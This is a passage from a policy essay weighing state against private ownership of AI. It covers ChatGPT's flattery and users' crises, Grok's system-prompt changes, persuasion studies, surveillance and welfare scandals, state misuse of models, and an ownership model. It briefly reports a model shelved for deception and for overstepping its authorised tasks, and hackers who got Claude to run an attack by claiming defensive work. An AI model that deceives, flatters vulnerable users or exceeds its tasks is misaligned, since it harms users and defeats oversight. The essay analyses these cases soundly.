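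The launch was hasty but hard to call misuse. The warning was about tone, and the evidence does not show that anyone had linked this version to a specific, serious harm. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

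OpenAI's conduct over the following months is harder to excuse. It went back to the March version, which had gains in mathematics, science and coding that it did not want to lose. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, including the March one. Since March, company leaders had also been receiving strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI replaced the model with the less flattering GPT-5 in August.

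Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. These numbers do not show how many of the crises the chatbot caused, because some of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users would have fallen ill anyway. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users fared worst, but lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more.

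Even so, by the summer the company knew of a serious danger to some users and kept the model as the default while it worked on a safer one. That comes close to knowingly accepting harm. How close depends on what executives knew in May and June and how quickly they could have acted. Outsiders can't determine either without the company's records.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company watches return visits because they show ChatGPT is useful. That is partly true, but people also return to a product because they cannot stop using it, and a count of visits does not separate the two reasons.

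### Lawsuits that come after the harm

Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The company was once worth more than $1 billion. Futurism reported that it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December, the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, since companion apps can fail for many reasons. But the case shows a weakness in lawsuits as a deterrent. They come after the harm, and if the claims exceed what a bankrupt company can pay, the families bear the rest of the loss.

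Control can also pass to a new owner through bankruptcy. TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, which are among the most private records a company can hold. Character.AI says user data will move with the platform, except data from users under 18. Users' conversations can therefore end up with a new owner, whatever the first owner intended.

### An owner's opinions

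Revenue does not explain every case. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, the chatbot on his social network X. In 2025, changes to Grok's instructions had visible effects within days. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July, xAI's instructions included a line that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims. After Grok posted antisemitic messages, xAI removed the line and apologised.

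Musk had publicly complained about the political slant of Grok's answers, but that does not prove he ordered either change. The cases do show that one person with access to the system prompt can make such a change.

Some effects are much harder to see. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) rebuilt X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok gives background on a post, and ran it on posts about abortion. Grok supplied supportive context more often for posts against abortion than for posts in favour of abortion rights. The researchers removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the slant to a single line, "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary", which is quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation*.

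The line does not mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may not have foreseen this effect. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace the slant to the line only because X had published how the feature works. If the prompt had been secret, outsiders might have measured the slant but could not have identified its source.

### How far a company could steer opinion in secret

A more deliberate owner might try to change what millions of people think without telling them, but the best direct evidence suggests that this is difficult. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and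 then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of secret argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for one open conversation. Companies cannot force people into open debates with a chatbot, so Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments, which assigned people to such debates, probably overstate the danger to democracy.

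Other work also finds that a mild slant does little by itself. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with their ordinary political leanings had no detectable persuasive effect in conversation, while models explicitly instructed to argue for one side did. The London School of Economics describes an experiment in which chatbots trained specifically to persuade were up to 51% more convincing than others. An owner who controls training can therefore make a chatbot much more persuasive, but one that argues openly for a side is also easier to notice.

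The eight-week experiment covered one policy, and a user who seldom talked about economics would have heard few of the arguments. A one-point shift may also matter in a close election if a company could achieve it across tens of millions of people. But we can learn little from the experiment about AI that helps people write or explains other people's posts to them.

UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports on an experiment in which 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty with help from a biased AI. Their own views moved toward the AI's position, and warning them about the bias did not reduce the shift.

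Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts while keeping the author's meaning. The models still shifted the posts, for example toward gun control and against atheism. The researchers then built a mathematical model of a social network in which AI alters the posts people send each other. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original view and what they see of their neighbors' views, and the AI pulls everything they see slightly toward a fixed position.

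The effect depends on how stubborn people are. Suppose that opinions run from 0 to 1, everyone starts at 0.5, and the AI moves each post 5% of the way toward 1, so a post at 0.5 shifts by 0.025. If people give only a fifth of the weight to their original view, average opinion eventually settles at about 0.58, a shift more than three times as large. If they give it four fifths, average opinion settles at about 0.506, barely above where it started. The eight-week experiment suggests that many people are fairly stubborn about policy, but it didn't include a social network, so the larger shift remains possible.

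Outsiders have some chance of catching such steering. For CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), Princeton researchers had 167 people in five US states with close Senate races put the same election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. A week after the November 2026 vote, ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers to people who asked whom they should have voted for, compared with 2 of 576 before the vote. It had also stopped citing the official voting-information source that OpenAI had built in, which 78% of such answers cited before the election. Most of the suggestions favored Democrats, though answers overall were no more partisan than before.

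The method can reveal a change in a model's behavior within days, though none of this shows that OpenAI was steering anyone. It works best when auditors know which questions to ask. If a company slanted answers on an obscure tax rule, or only for some users, the slant could go unnoticed for much longer.

### What holds a company back

The reply to the commercial argument is that companies also have reasons to behave well, such as protecting their reputation. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, they started complaining at once, and OpenAI withdrew it within a weekend. But those users could see the flattery. People don't complain about a slant they haven't noticed, so reputation protects them only from harm they can recognise.

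Lawsuits can address older harms, and the sums can be large, as in Meta's settlement over children's safety. But a victim has to know about the harm and connect it to the company, which is possible when a family can read the conversations but close to impossible for a voter whose opinion moved by one point.

Employees can see problems that the public cannot. The tone team spotted the problem with ChatGPT before any customer did, and much of what outsiders know about the decision to launch comes from staff who talked to reporters, some of them anonymously for fear of losing their jobs. The team's objection did not stop the launch, so staff dissent does more to inform outsiders than to restrain a company, at least until enough people threaten to leave. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with model behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good.

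Competitors have the skill and motive to expose each other's faults. They can test a rival's public product as thoroughly as any regulator without special access could, but they can't test models the rival keeps in-house. They also have little reason to publicise a practice they share.

Some companies have also written a duty to the public into their charters. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are public-benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in the charter. This duty applies whether or not anyone outside the company notices a harm. But people harmed by a model cannot sue to enforce it. Only shareholders can, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The charter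 therefore protects directors who choose caution over profit from investors who object, but it leaves that choice to the directors. Schneier and Sanders doubt that anyone thinks OpenAI and Anthropic really put their missions ahead of profit.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against that view. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had dropped the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI cancelled a launch in a competitive market over a fault that customers had not seen. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

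The decision deserves credit, but it is limited evidence that a company will put caution ahead of profit. Customers would not want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so caution was largely in the company's commercial interest too. A harder test is a model that pleases its buyers but harms someone else. Anthropic's refusal of certain military terms, covered in a later section, comes closer to that test because the customer wanted something the company would not sell.

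### Private ownership or competition

A government that took over an AI company would remove the pressures that come from private ownership, but not those that come from competition. Public officials would have no subscriptions to sell, so they would have less reason to keep lonely people talking to a chatbot. They might also pay for safety training that benefits everyone, which the model maker in Tsoy's market has too little reason to do. Schneier and Sanders expect public laboratories to cooperate more and to waste less on duplicate training runs.

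Haste is a problem under government control too, because governments also compete. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 role-playing games in which participants acted as governments and AI companies. The players who ran companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. But the facilitators concluded that nations, like companies, have strong incentives to race, and that the losing side often used military force to stop the winner. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it rests on the impressions of three facilitators and the players risked nothing real.

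History provides firmer evidence that public ownership does not prevent haste. NASA had no shareholders, yet it launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 after a contractor's engineers had warned against flying in the cold. All seven people on board died, and a presidential commission found that schedule pressure had contributed to the accident.

Private ownership without competition would not obviously be safer either. A company with no rivals could take its time, but its customers could not leave if it grew careless. Competition improves products that buyers can judge, as Tsoy's agencies show, but it penalises caution when buyers cannot tell how safe a product is. The effect of competition on safety therefore depends on how much customers can find out about a model.

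Neither competition nor the pursuit of revenue explains the changes to Grok's instructions well. No rival forced xAI to make them, and they are unlikely to have increased its revenue. Making them took only access to the system prompt and a view to promote, and a minister in charge of a state chatbot could have both.

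## The case against state control: abuse of public power

A minister in charge of a state chatbot would also have powers that Musk lacks, such as sending the police to the home of someone who complained about its answers. The argument against state control starts from the fact that states command police and armies, collect taxes and compel people to hand over records. They can also classify what they do, and people who reveal it may go to prison. Some officeholders will use these powers against opponents or unpopular minorities, and AI lets them do so with fewer staff. If this is right, a state that controls powerful AI will misuse it in worse ways than a company would.

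Nobody seriously disputes that states have these powers. Companies keep secrets too, as Anthropic's redactions showed, but a company can usually only dismiss or sue the person who leaked them. How often officials use their powers against their own people, and how much AI helps them, are empirical questions. Even if the abuses are common, concluding that states should not control the models requires further argument.

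### Policing by platform in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, a region of western China with about 13 million Turkic Muslims, police use a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). It combines records on residents, including their phone use, travel and family ties, and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how the group reverse-engineered the police app connected to the platform.

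The Xinjiang Party Committee's leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017) covers one week in June 2017 in four southern prefectures. The platform flagged 24,412 people. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two in three, to "education and training", the official name for the detention camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention. The prefecture figures in the English translation add up to 200 more than the total, so the numbers may contain small errors.

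A second leak lists more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, with the reason for each detention. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) found that most had done nothing illegal. Some had studied the Quran without permission or repeatedly switched off their phones. Officials detained one woman because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch rang it. Officials cited terrorism or extremism in about a tenth of the entries but alleged no act of violence in any of them. Police and other officials apparently made these decisions without any prosecutor or court, although China's constitution requires a prosecutor or court to approve an arrest. The United Nations' *China responsible for serious human rights violations in Xinjiang province* reports that the UN human rights office later concluded that the detentions "may constitute international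 crimes".

The mass detentions happened because Party officials intended them. One local official told Human Rights Watch that each area had a quota for arrests.

The same official said the platform produced more alerts than anyone could check, so tired officials began coaching villagers through the questions and recording that all was well. The technology was fairly crude, since it mostly looked for listed behaviours, and it needed thousands of people to act on the results. An AI system that could question villagers and check their answers against their messages would not get tired. This is the best evidence that AI reduces the labour needed for repression, because here the shortage of willing workers spared some people.

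### Searching Americans' messages

Democratic governments have also spied on their opponents. In 1964 the FBI, which had bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, sent him an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. A Senate committee exposed this and other abuses in the 1970s, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created a secret court to supervise intelligence surveillance.

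Section 702, which Congress added to the act in 2008, lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without individual warrants. They also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI may search the results for a particular American. In one case it searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers found enough of a foreign connection for only eight of the search terms. Civil-liberties groups still cite the case, and they warn that AI has made it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyse Americans' data, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*

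The government counted up to 3.4 million FBI searches for Americans under Section 702 in 2021. After a change in counting methods and repeated tightening of the rules, the number fell to 5,518 in the year to November 2024, then rose to 7,413 the next year, according to The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches on Americans*. The government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* reports 98.9% compliance with the rules. The Justice Department's inspector general found fewer violations but could not say they were "entirely in the past", according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025).

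On 17 March 2026, eight days before the date on the fact sheet, the surveillance court issued a secret ruling on the programme. Analysts had been using filters to narrow large sets of results down to one American's messages, without the approvals and records that the law requires for a search. The court held that this was a search but authorised another year of collection, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Critics argue in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that these searches escaped audit because nobody had logged them as searches, in which case the compliance rate would not include them.

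Federal law gave the government until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary, and by 27 October it had published neither. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) says the ruling describes "serious abuses". Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies meant to evade the rules, misread them or did not care. The FBI blamed most of its earlier violations on staff who misunderstood the rules, so carelessness is the most likely explanation for those. Carelessness is much less sinister than Xinjiang, but someone with worse motives would find the same tools just as useful.

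### Debts that people did not owe

Officials can also do great harm without intending to. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported every two weeks. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The government then asked such people to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

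When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023, a royal commission found that department lawyers had advised, before the scheme began, that it would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention this. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against the method, but the department kept using it and did not challenge the rulings in open court.

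The averaging was an error, but continuing it was indifference at best. For officials who had read the legal advice, continuing also meets the definition of owner misuse, because they knowingly let serious harm fall on people who could not easily fight back.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay years of childcare benefits, often over small mistakes in their paperwork. A risk model selected applications for closer checks partly by whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found that in 2018 the tax authority still held unnecessary records of dual nationality for about 1.4 million people, and fined it €2.75 million. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The harm came from a harsh law, discriminatory selection and indifference to parents' complaints. Parents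 who went to court lost, because the highest administrative court upheld the full repayments until 2019.

Neither scheme used anything like a modern language model, but the US government's use of such models shows that newer technology does not remove the problem. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, had used a language model to pick contracts for cancellation at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The program showed the model only the opening pages of each contract. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000, an error made worse by haste.

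US agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). Most are probably harmless. The risk is that a citizen who gets a wrong decision from an agency, such as the tax office, cannot switch to another one.

### What a chatbot may say

Most of China's well-known chatbots come from private companies, but the state openly decides much of what they may say. Rules in force since August 2023 require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that threatens state power. A 2024 technical standard sets out a test for this. Developers must keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so that a company can't comply by making its chatbot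 avoid politics altogether.

The United States has no such rule for the public, but in July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A government may reasonably set terms for its own purchases, but companies with large federal contracts may find it simpler to train one model for everyone than to maintain a separate one for the government.

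The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that state ownership would make every decision about a model's design and permitted answers political. It points out that the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and could put similar pressure on an AI company. This example supports the argument well because officials used ownership rights for political ends. R Street also cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. The government does not own those broadcasters, so that case shows that a regulator can threaten speech without state ownership.

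### Governments as users of other people's models

Some of the best-documented state abuses of language models involve American companies' models. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, using fake accounts and complaints from invented foreign residents. The model refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign.

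The user's reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and over 100 tactics against critics of the Communist Party, such as posting a living dissident's obituary. They also mentioned that the operators ran Chinese models themselves, including DeepSeek and Qwen. The campaign against Takaichi had little effect, and no meme that OpenAI found had more than 108 recorded views. Harassment of individual dissidents may have done more damage, but that damage is harder to measure.

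In November 2025 the private company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, the company's model, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive work for a security firm, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) summarises OpenAI's October 2026 report, which describes two further influence campaigns. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently believed it was genuine, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. They also claimed to have tricked Peruvian schools into holding events in honour of Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles in the Second World War. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians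 and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that at least one event took place and that, after a Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI gave the Russian campaign the second-highest rating on its six-step scale of impact, its highest rating for any operation so far.

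The Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, most of them about the war between the United States and Iran.

Headlines overstated the campaigns' links to governments. OpenAI did not name the Russian operators, though it saw signs of a successor to the network of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran propaganda operations and the Wagner mercenary group. The Iranian campaign looked like the work of a firm for hire. The Russians also used AI for only a small part of their work, mostly to write reports for their superiors, and sometimes claimed credit for other people's work. AI therefore seems to have saved less labor in propaganda than it could save in sorting through police records.

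These were outside users, so their conduct was not misuse by the model's owner. OpenAI could refuse to help with the plan against Takaichi, read the user's messages, ban the account and make the campaign public. If a government had used its own model, it would have faced no unwanted refusals and only its own staff would have seen the logs, so the public would probably never have heard of the campaign.

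But a government doesn't have to buy a company to get this freedom. The Chinese police already had it, because they could run models with published weights on their own computers. Ownership would also give a government the newest models, including those that companies keep in-house, and staff who could train them for the purpose. It would remove a possible obstacle too, since a private supplier can decline a customer's terms, as Anthropic did with some of the Pentagon's.

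Company reports have their own weakness, since a company chooses what to publish and can gain from the choice. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that tried to influence American arguments about AI. OpenAI found no evidence that the accounts reached many people, but it has a stake in those arguments.

### The atomic monopoly

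The closest precedent for a state monopoly on a powerful technology is the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion between 1942 and 1946 to build it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and that they received little information. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, agreed in 1943 to stop asking about the project's plants and received a full account only after he became president in April 1945.

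The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear technology under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which alone could own and produce the material for bombs. Companies such as General Electric ran some of the plants under contract. The Act made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. But Congress gained a joint committee of 18 members to oversee the commission, and many more legislators knew about the programme than during the war.

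Secrecy still hid serious abuses. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients without their informed consent. In an April 1947 memo, the commission instructed staff to withhold documents about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. In December 1949, the Hanford plant in Washington state released radioactive iodine over nearby farms and towns as an experiment. Residents learned of it in 1986. Officials did not need to hide the injections from the patients to protect secrets from the Soviet Union, and the memo shows that they had other reasons.

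The government's monopoly on nuclear power ended before the secrecy did. By 1953 Britain and the Soviet Union were working on nuclear power, and American companies would not invest in reactors they could not own or patent. The Eisenhower administration also preferred private enterprise. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence and see some of the secret information, while the government kept the weapons. Insurers would not cover a major accident, so in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability, which left the public with part of the risk. The 1954 act also required the Atomic Energy Commission to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and critics thought it too close to the industry. Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

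An agency that both owned AI models and regulated them would have a similar conflict. But a government would find it harder to monopolize AI than atomic energy. The atomic monopoly began before any company had a reactor to sell, whereas companies built modern AI and more than a billion people already use it. A bomb also needs scarce uranium or plutonium and huge factories, while anyone can copy a file of weights.

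The precedent may also understate the danger to citizens at home. A president could hardly use an atomic bomb to identify protesters, but Bostrom points out that advanced AI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda and policing. He adds that it might make a coup easier, which a later section examines.

### Checks that bind officials

Defenders of state control reply that officials answer to people whom a chief executive can ignore. Their strongest evidence is how the welfare scandals ended. Courts and a royal commission established what had happened in Australia. In the Netherlands, journalists and members of parliament pursued the tax authority until the government fell. No law required OpenAI to publish a comparable account of what its executives knew about ChatGPT users in crisis.

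Constitutions also restrain governments more than companies. In the United States, the protections of free speech and against unreasonable searches bind the government, but a private company can ban a user for a lawful opinion. However, public ownership of a chatbot would not automatically extend those rights to its users. Courts let the government choose its own message, and they might treat the chatbot's answers as government speech.

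These checks depend on someone outside the programme knowing about it, so secrecy weakens nearly all of them. The table compares how they work in different settings.

| Check | Open programme in a democracy | Classified programme in a democracy | Autocracy | Private company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Voters can remove the government | Voters cannot judge what they do not know about | None, or managed | None |
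| Courts | People can sue over decisions about them | A secret court may rule, but few people can prove they have a case | Rulers control them | Ordinary lawsuits, with few constitutional limits |
| Legislature | Public hearings and control of the budget | Some members know but cannot speak freely | Approves what rulers decide | Can question executives and change the law |
| Inspectors | Mostly public reports | Cleared staff, with reports often secret | Answer to the rulers | Only where a law or contract provides for them |
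| Records laws | Anyone can request files | Exempt | Weak, with wide exemptions | Do not apply, though listed companies must publish some facts |

The American surveillance programme under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act shows how secrecy can limit checks on government power. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the people who sued could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, did find improper filters in the programme. Any senator could read Senator Ron Wyden's classified letter about that ruling, but none could tell voters what it said. Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, but collection continued because the court's March order ran for a year.

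Oversight officials can also lose their independence. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the 90-year-old rule that had let Congress protect the heads of many independent agencies from dismissal, as Caputo explains. A president can now remove most of them over a disagreement. This arguably makes responsibility clearer, because voters know whom to blame, but it also means that a regulator who objects to the president's use of AI can be fired the same day.

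Foreigners have the fewest protections, since they cannot vote in the country that controls the AI and usually have weak claims in its courts. Bostrom calculates that an American state project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership and influence, whereas anyone with the money and access could buy shares in a listed company. Small shareholders get little control, as Anthropic's share structure shows, so this comparison is more about sharing profits than preventing misuse.

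### AI as a tool for overseers

AI could also make governments easier to check. Caputo argues that modern government has long needed experts to handle complicated problems, but courts, legislators and the public struggle to follow what the experts do. The usual remedy is more paperwork, which makes agencies slower and no easier to understand. The US Environmental Protection Agency took three years and processed 700,000 public comments to change a single number in its standard for fine-particle pollution. AI could help an agency get through the comments, and help a judge or congressional aide find the few assumptions on which the decision depends, which would otherwise take a team of specialists.

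Caputo sets three legal conditions for this. Agencies would have to keep a dossier on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. When an update changed a model enough to amend the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through the formal process again. Courts would defer to an agency only if it had audited its AI against set standards, instead of trusting its expertise. Each field would also need its own tests and legal safeguards. Caputo thinks current systems could support this, but considers a deeper review, in which courts check whether the reasoning itself is sound, more speculative because it would require advances in alignment and interpretability that have not yet happened.

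The plan suits decisions that already leave a public record, such as pollution limits and benefit claims. It would help less with surveillance, where the dossier would be secret, and not at all in Xinjiang. The plan also depends on skilled staff, and the US government is cutting its expert workforce while it adopts AI.

Even for ordinary programmes, a dossier's value depends heavily on who writes it. The officials behind Robodebt sent cabinet a proposal that left out the legal problem, and they could have left it out of a dossier too. An independent audit would have been harder to evade, because running the method on a few hundred real claims would have shown that it failed for people with irregular earnings, who make up a large share of those on benefits.

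## How opacity changes the comparison between owners

An independent audit could have exposed Robodebt because anyone could check its arithmetic. Ownership matters more when outsiders cannot check a system so easily, and an economic model helps to explain why. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a company to do so, with prisons as their main example. The model assumes a well-meaning government, but it is fairly easy to adapt to opaque systems and to governments that mean harm.

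### Why companies cut too much and states improve too little

Suppose a government wants someone to run a prison for several years and signs a contract with a manager. The contract can cover the number of cells and meals, but it cannot cover everything. The manager can put effort into two kinds of idea:

- Cutting costs: effort e saves c(e) but does harm b(e), for example because the prison hires cheaper and less capable guards.
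- Improving quality: effort i produces an improvement worth β(i) after its running costs, such as a better rehabilitation programme.

Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money. The manager and the government can both see the harm, but neither can prove it to a court, so the contract cannot forbid it.

Residual control rights then determine what happens. A manager who owns the prison can cut costs without asking anyone, but needs the government's approval if the government owns it.

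Society gains c − b + β, minus the effort spent. Let c′, b′ and β′ stand for the extra saving, harm and improvement from one more unit of effort. Society gains most if the manager keeps adding each kind of effort until the last unit adds a net benefit of 1, so that c′ − b′ = 1 for cost cutting and β′ = 1 for quality.

A private owner keeps all the savings from cutting costs and bears none of the harm, so it continues cutting them until c′ = 1. To profit from a quality improvement, the owner has to negotiate a higher price with the government, its only customer. Hart and colleagues assume the two sides split the gain equally, so the owner stops improving quality when β′/2 = 1, which is too early.

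A state manager has to negotiate with the government over both kinds of idea. The government bears the harm from a saving, so it rewards the manager only for the saving minus the harm. It can also replace the manager and keep part of the idea, so only a share λ of the gain depends on the manager, who gets half of that share. λ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how hard the manager is to replace.

| | Cost cutting | Quality improvement |
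|---|---|---|
| Ideal | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| State owner | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

Private owners therefore cut costs too much, because someone else bears the harm. State managers do too little to cut costs or improve quality, because someone else gets most of the benefit. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality may be higher or lower.

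Private ownership is better when cost cutting does little harm. State ownership is clearly better when the harm nearly cancels the savings and either quality improvements matter little or state managers are hard to replace. Hart and colleagues thought that prisons met the conditions for state ownership fairly well, especially maximum-security prisons, because no contract can specify exactly when a guard may use force.

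Unlike prisons, AI companies also sell to the public. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, extends the argument to companies that sell to the public by treating regulation as a contract between the government and the company. If regulators could foresee every situation, they could write rules for each one, and ownership would not matter. For an AI company, harmful cost cutting might mean shorter safety tests or fewer staff watching for misuse. A quality improvement might be a more capable model or a better safeguard.

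Hart and colleagues' other examples support different conclusions about AI. They favoured private weapons makers because innovation is very important in weapons design and a contract can specify how a weapon must perform. They favoured state control of foreign policy because nobody can predict what the government will need, and a private contractor could demand more money whenever the government changed course. Powerful AI needs innovation, as weapons design does, but it is also unpredictable, as foreign policy is.

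### An example with numbers

A made-up example shows how the ranking can change. It assumes c = 4√e, b = δe, β = 4√i and λ = 0.8, where a higher δ means that cost cutting does more harm.

The private owner cuts costs until e = 4, which saves 8 and does harm of 4δ. The owner also puts one unit of effort into quality, which produces an improvement worth 4. After subtracting the five units of effort, the total gain is 7 − 4δ.

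The state manager works much less. With δ = 1, effort on cost cutting is only 0.33, which saves 2.29 and causes harm of 0.33. Effort on quality is 0.64, which produces an improvement worth 3.2. The total gain, after subtracting harm and effort, is 4.19.

| | Ideal | Private owner | State owner | Private owner, half the harm charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5 | 6.67 | 5.00 | 4.56 | 5.56 |
| δ = 1 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 4.19 | 4.78 |

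The private owner does better when cost cutting is mildly harmful, and the state does better when it is very harmful, with a tie when δ is about 0.64. Opacity makes the harm from an AI company's cost cutting hard to measure, and people who cannot measure it cannot tell which owner the model favours.

Opacity also undermines Hart and colleagues' assumption that the government can see the harm even though it cannot prove it. This assumption is plausible for a prison, which inspectors can visit, but the officials in charge of a state AI laboratory might see the savings and miss the harm. In the example, the state manager would then be rewarded for the whole saving and raise cost-cutting effort from 0.33 to 0.64.

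At δ = 1, the total gain rises from 4.19 to 4.48 because the state manager had been cutting too little, and ignoring the harm brings the effort closer to the ideal. At δ = 3, where the harm is much greater, the officials' failure to see it lowers the total from 3.49 to 3.20. Even then, the state does far better than a private owner, who produces a loss of 5.

In this example, a state laboratory might do less damage than a company mostly because its staff gain little by cutting corners, and only partly because it is well supervised. But states sometimes give their officials strong reasons to cut corners, as Australia did with Robodebt's promised savings.

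### Ambulances, nursing homes and prisons

The best test of the model comes from Stockholm, which has both private and public ambulances. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, compared patients who called from the same area of roughly 190 by 140 metres. Dispatchers choose an ambulance without regard to who owns it, so whether these patients got a private or a public one was close to random.

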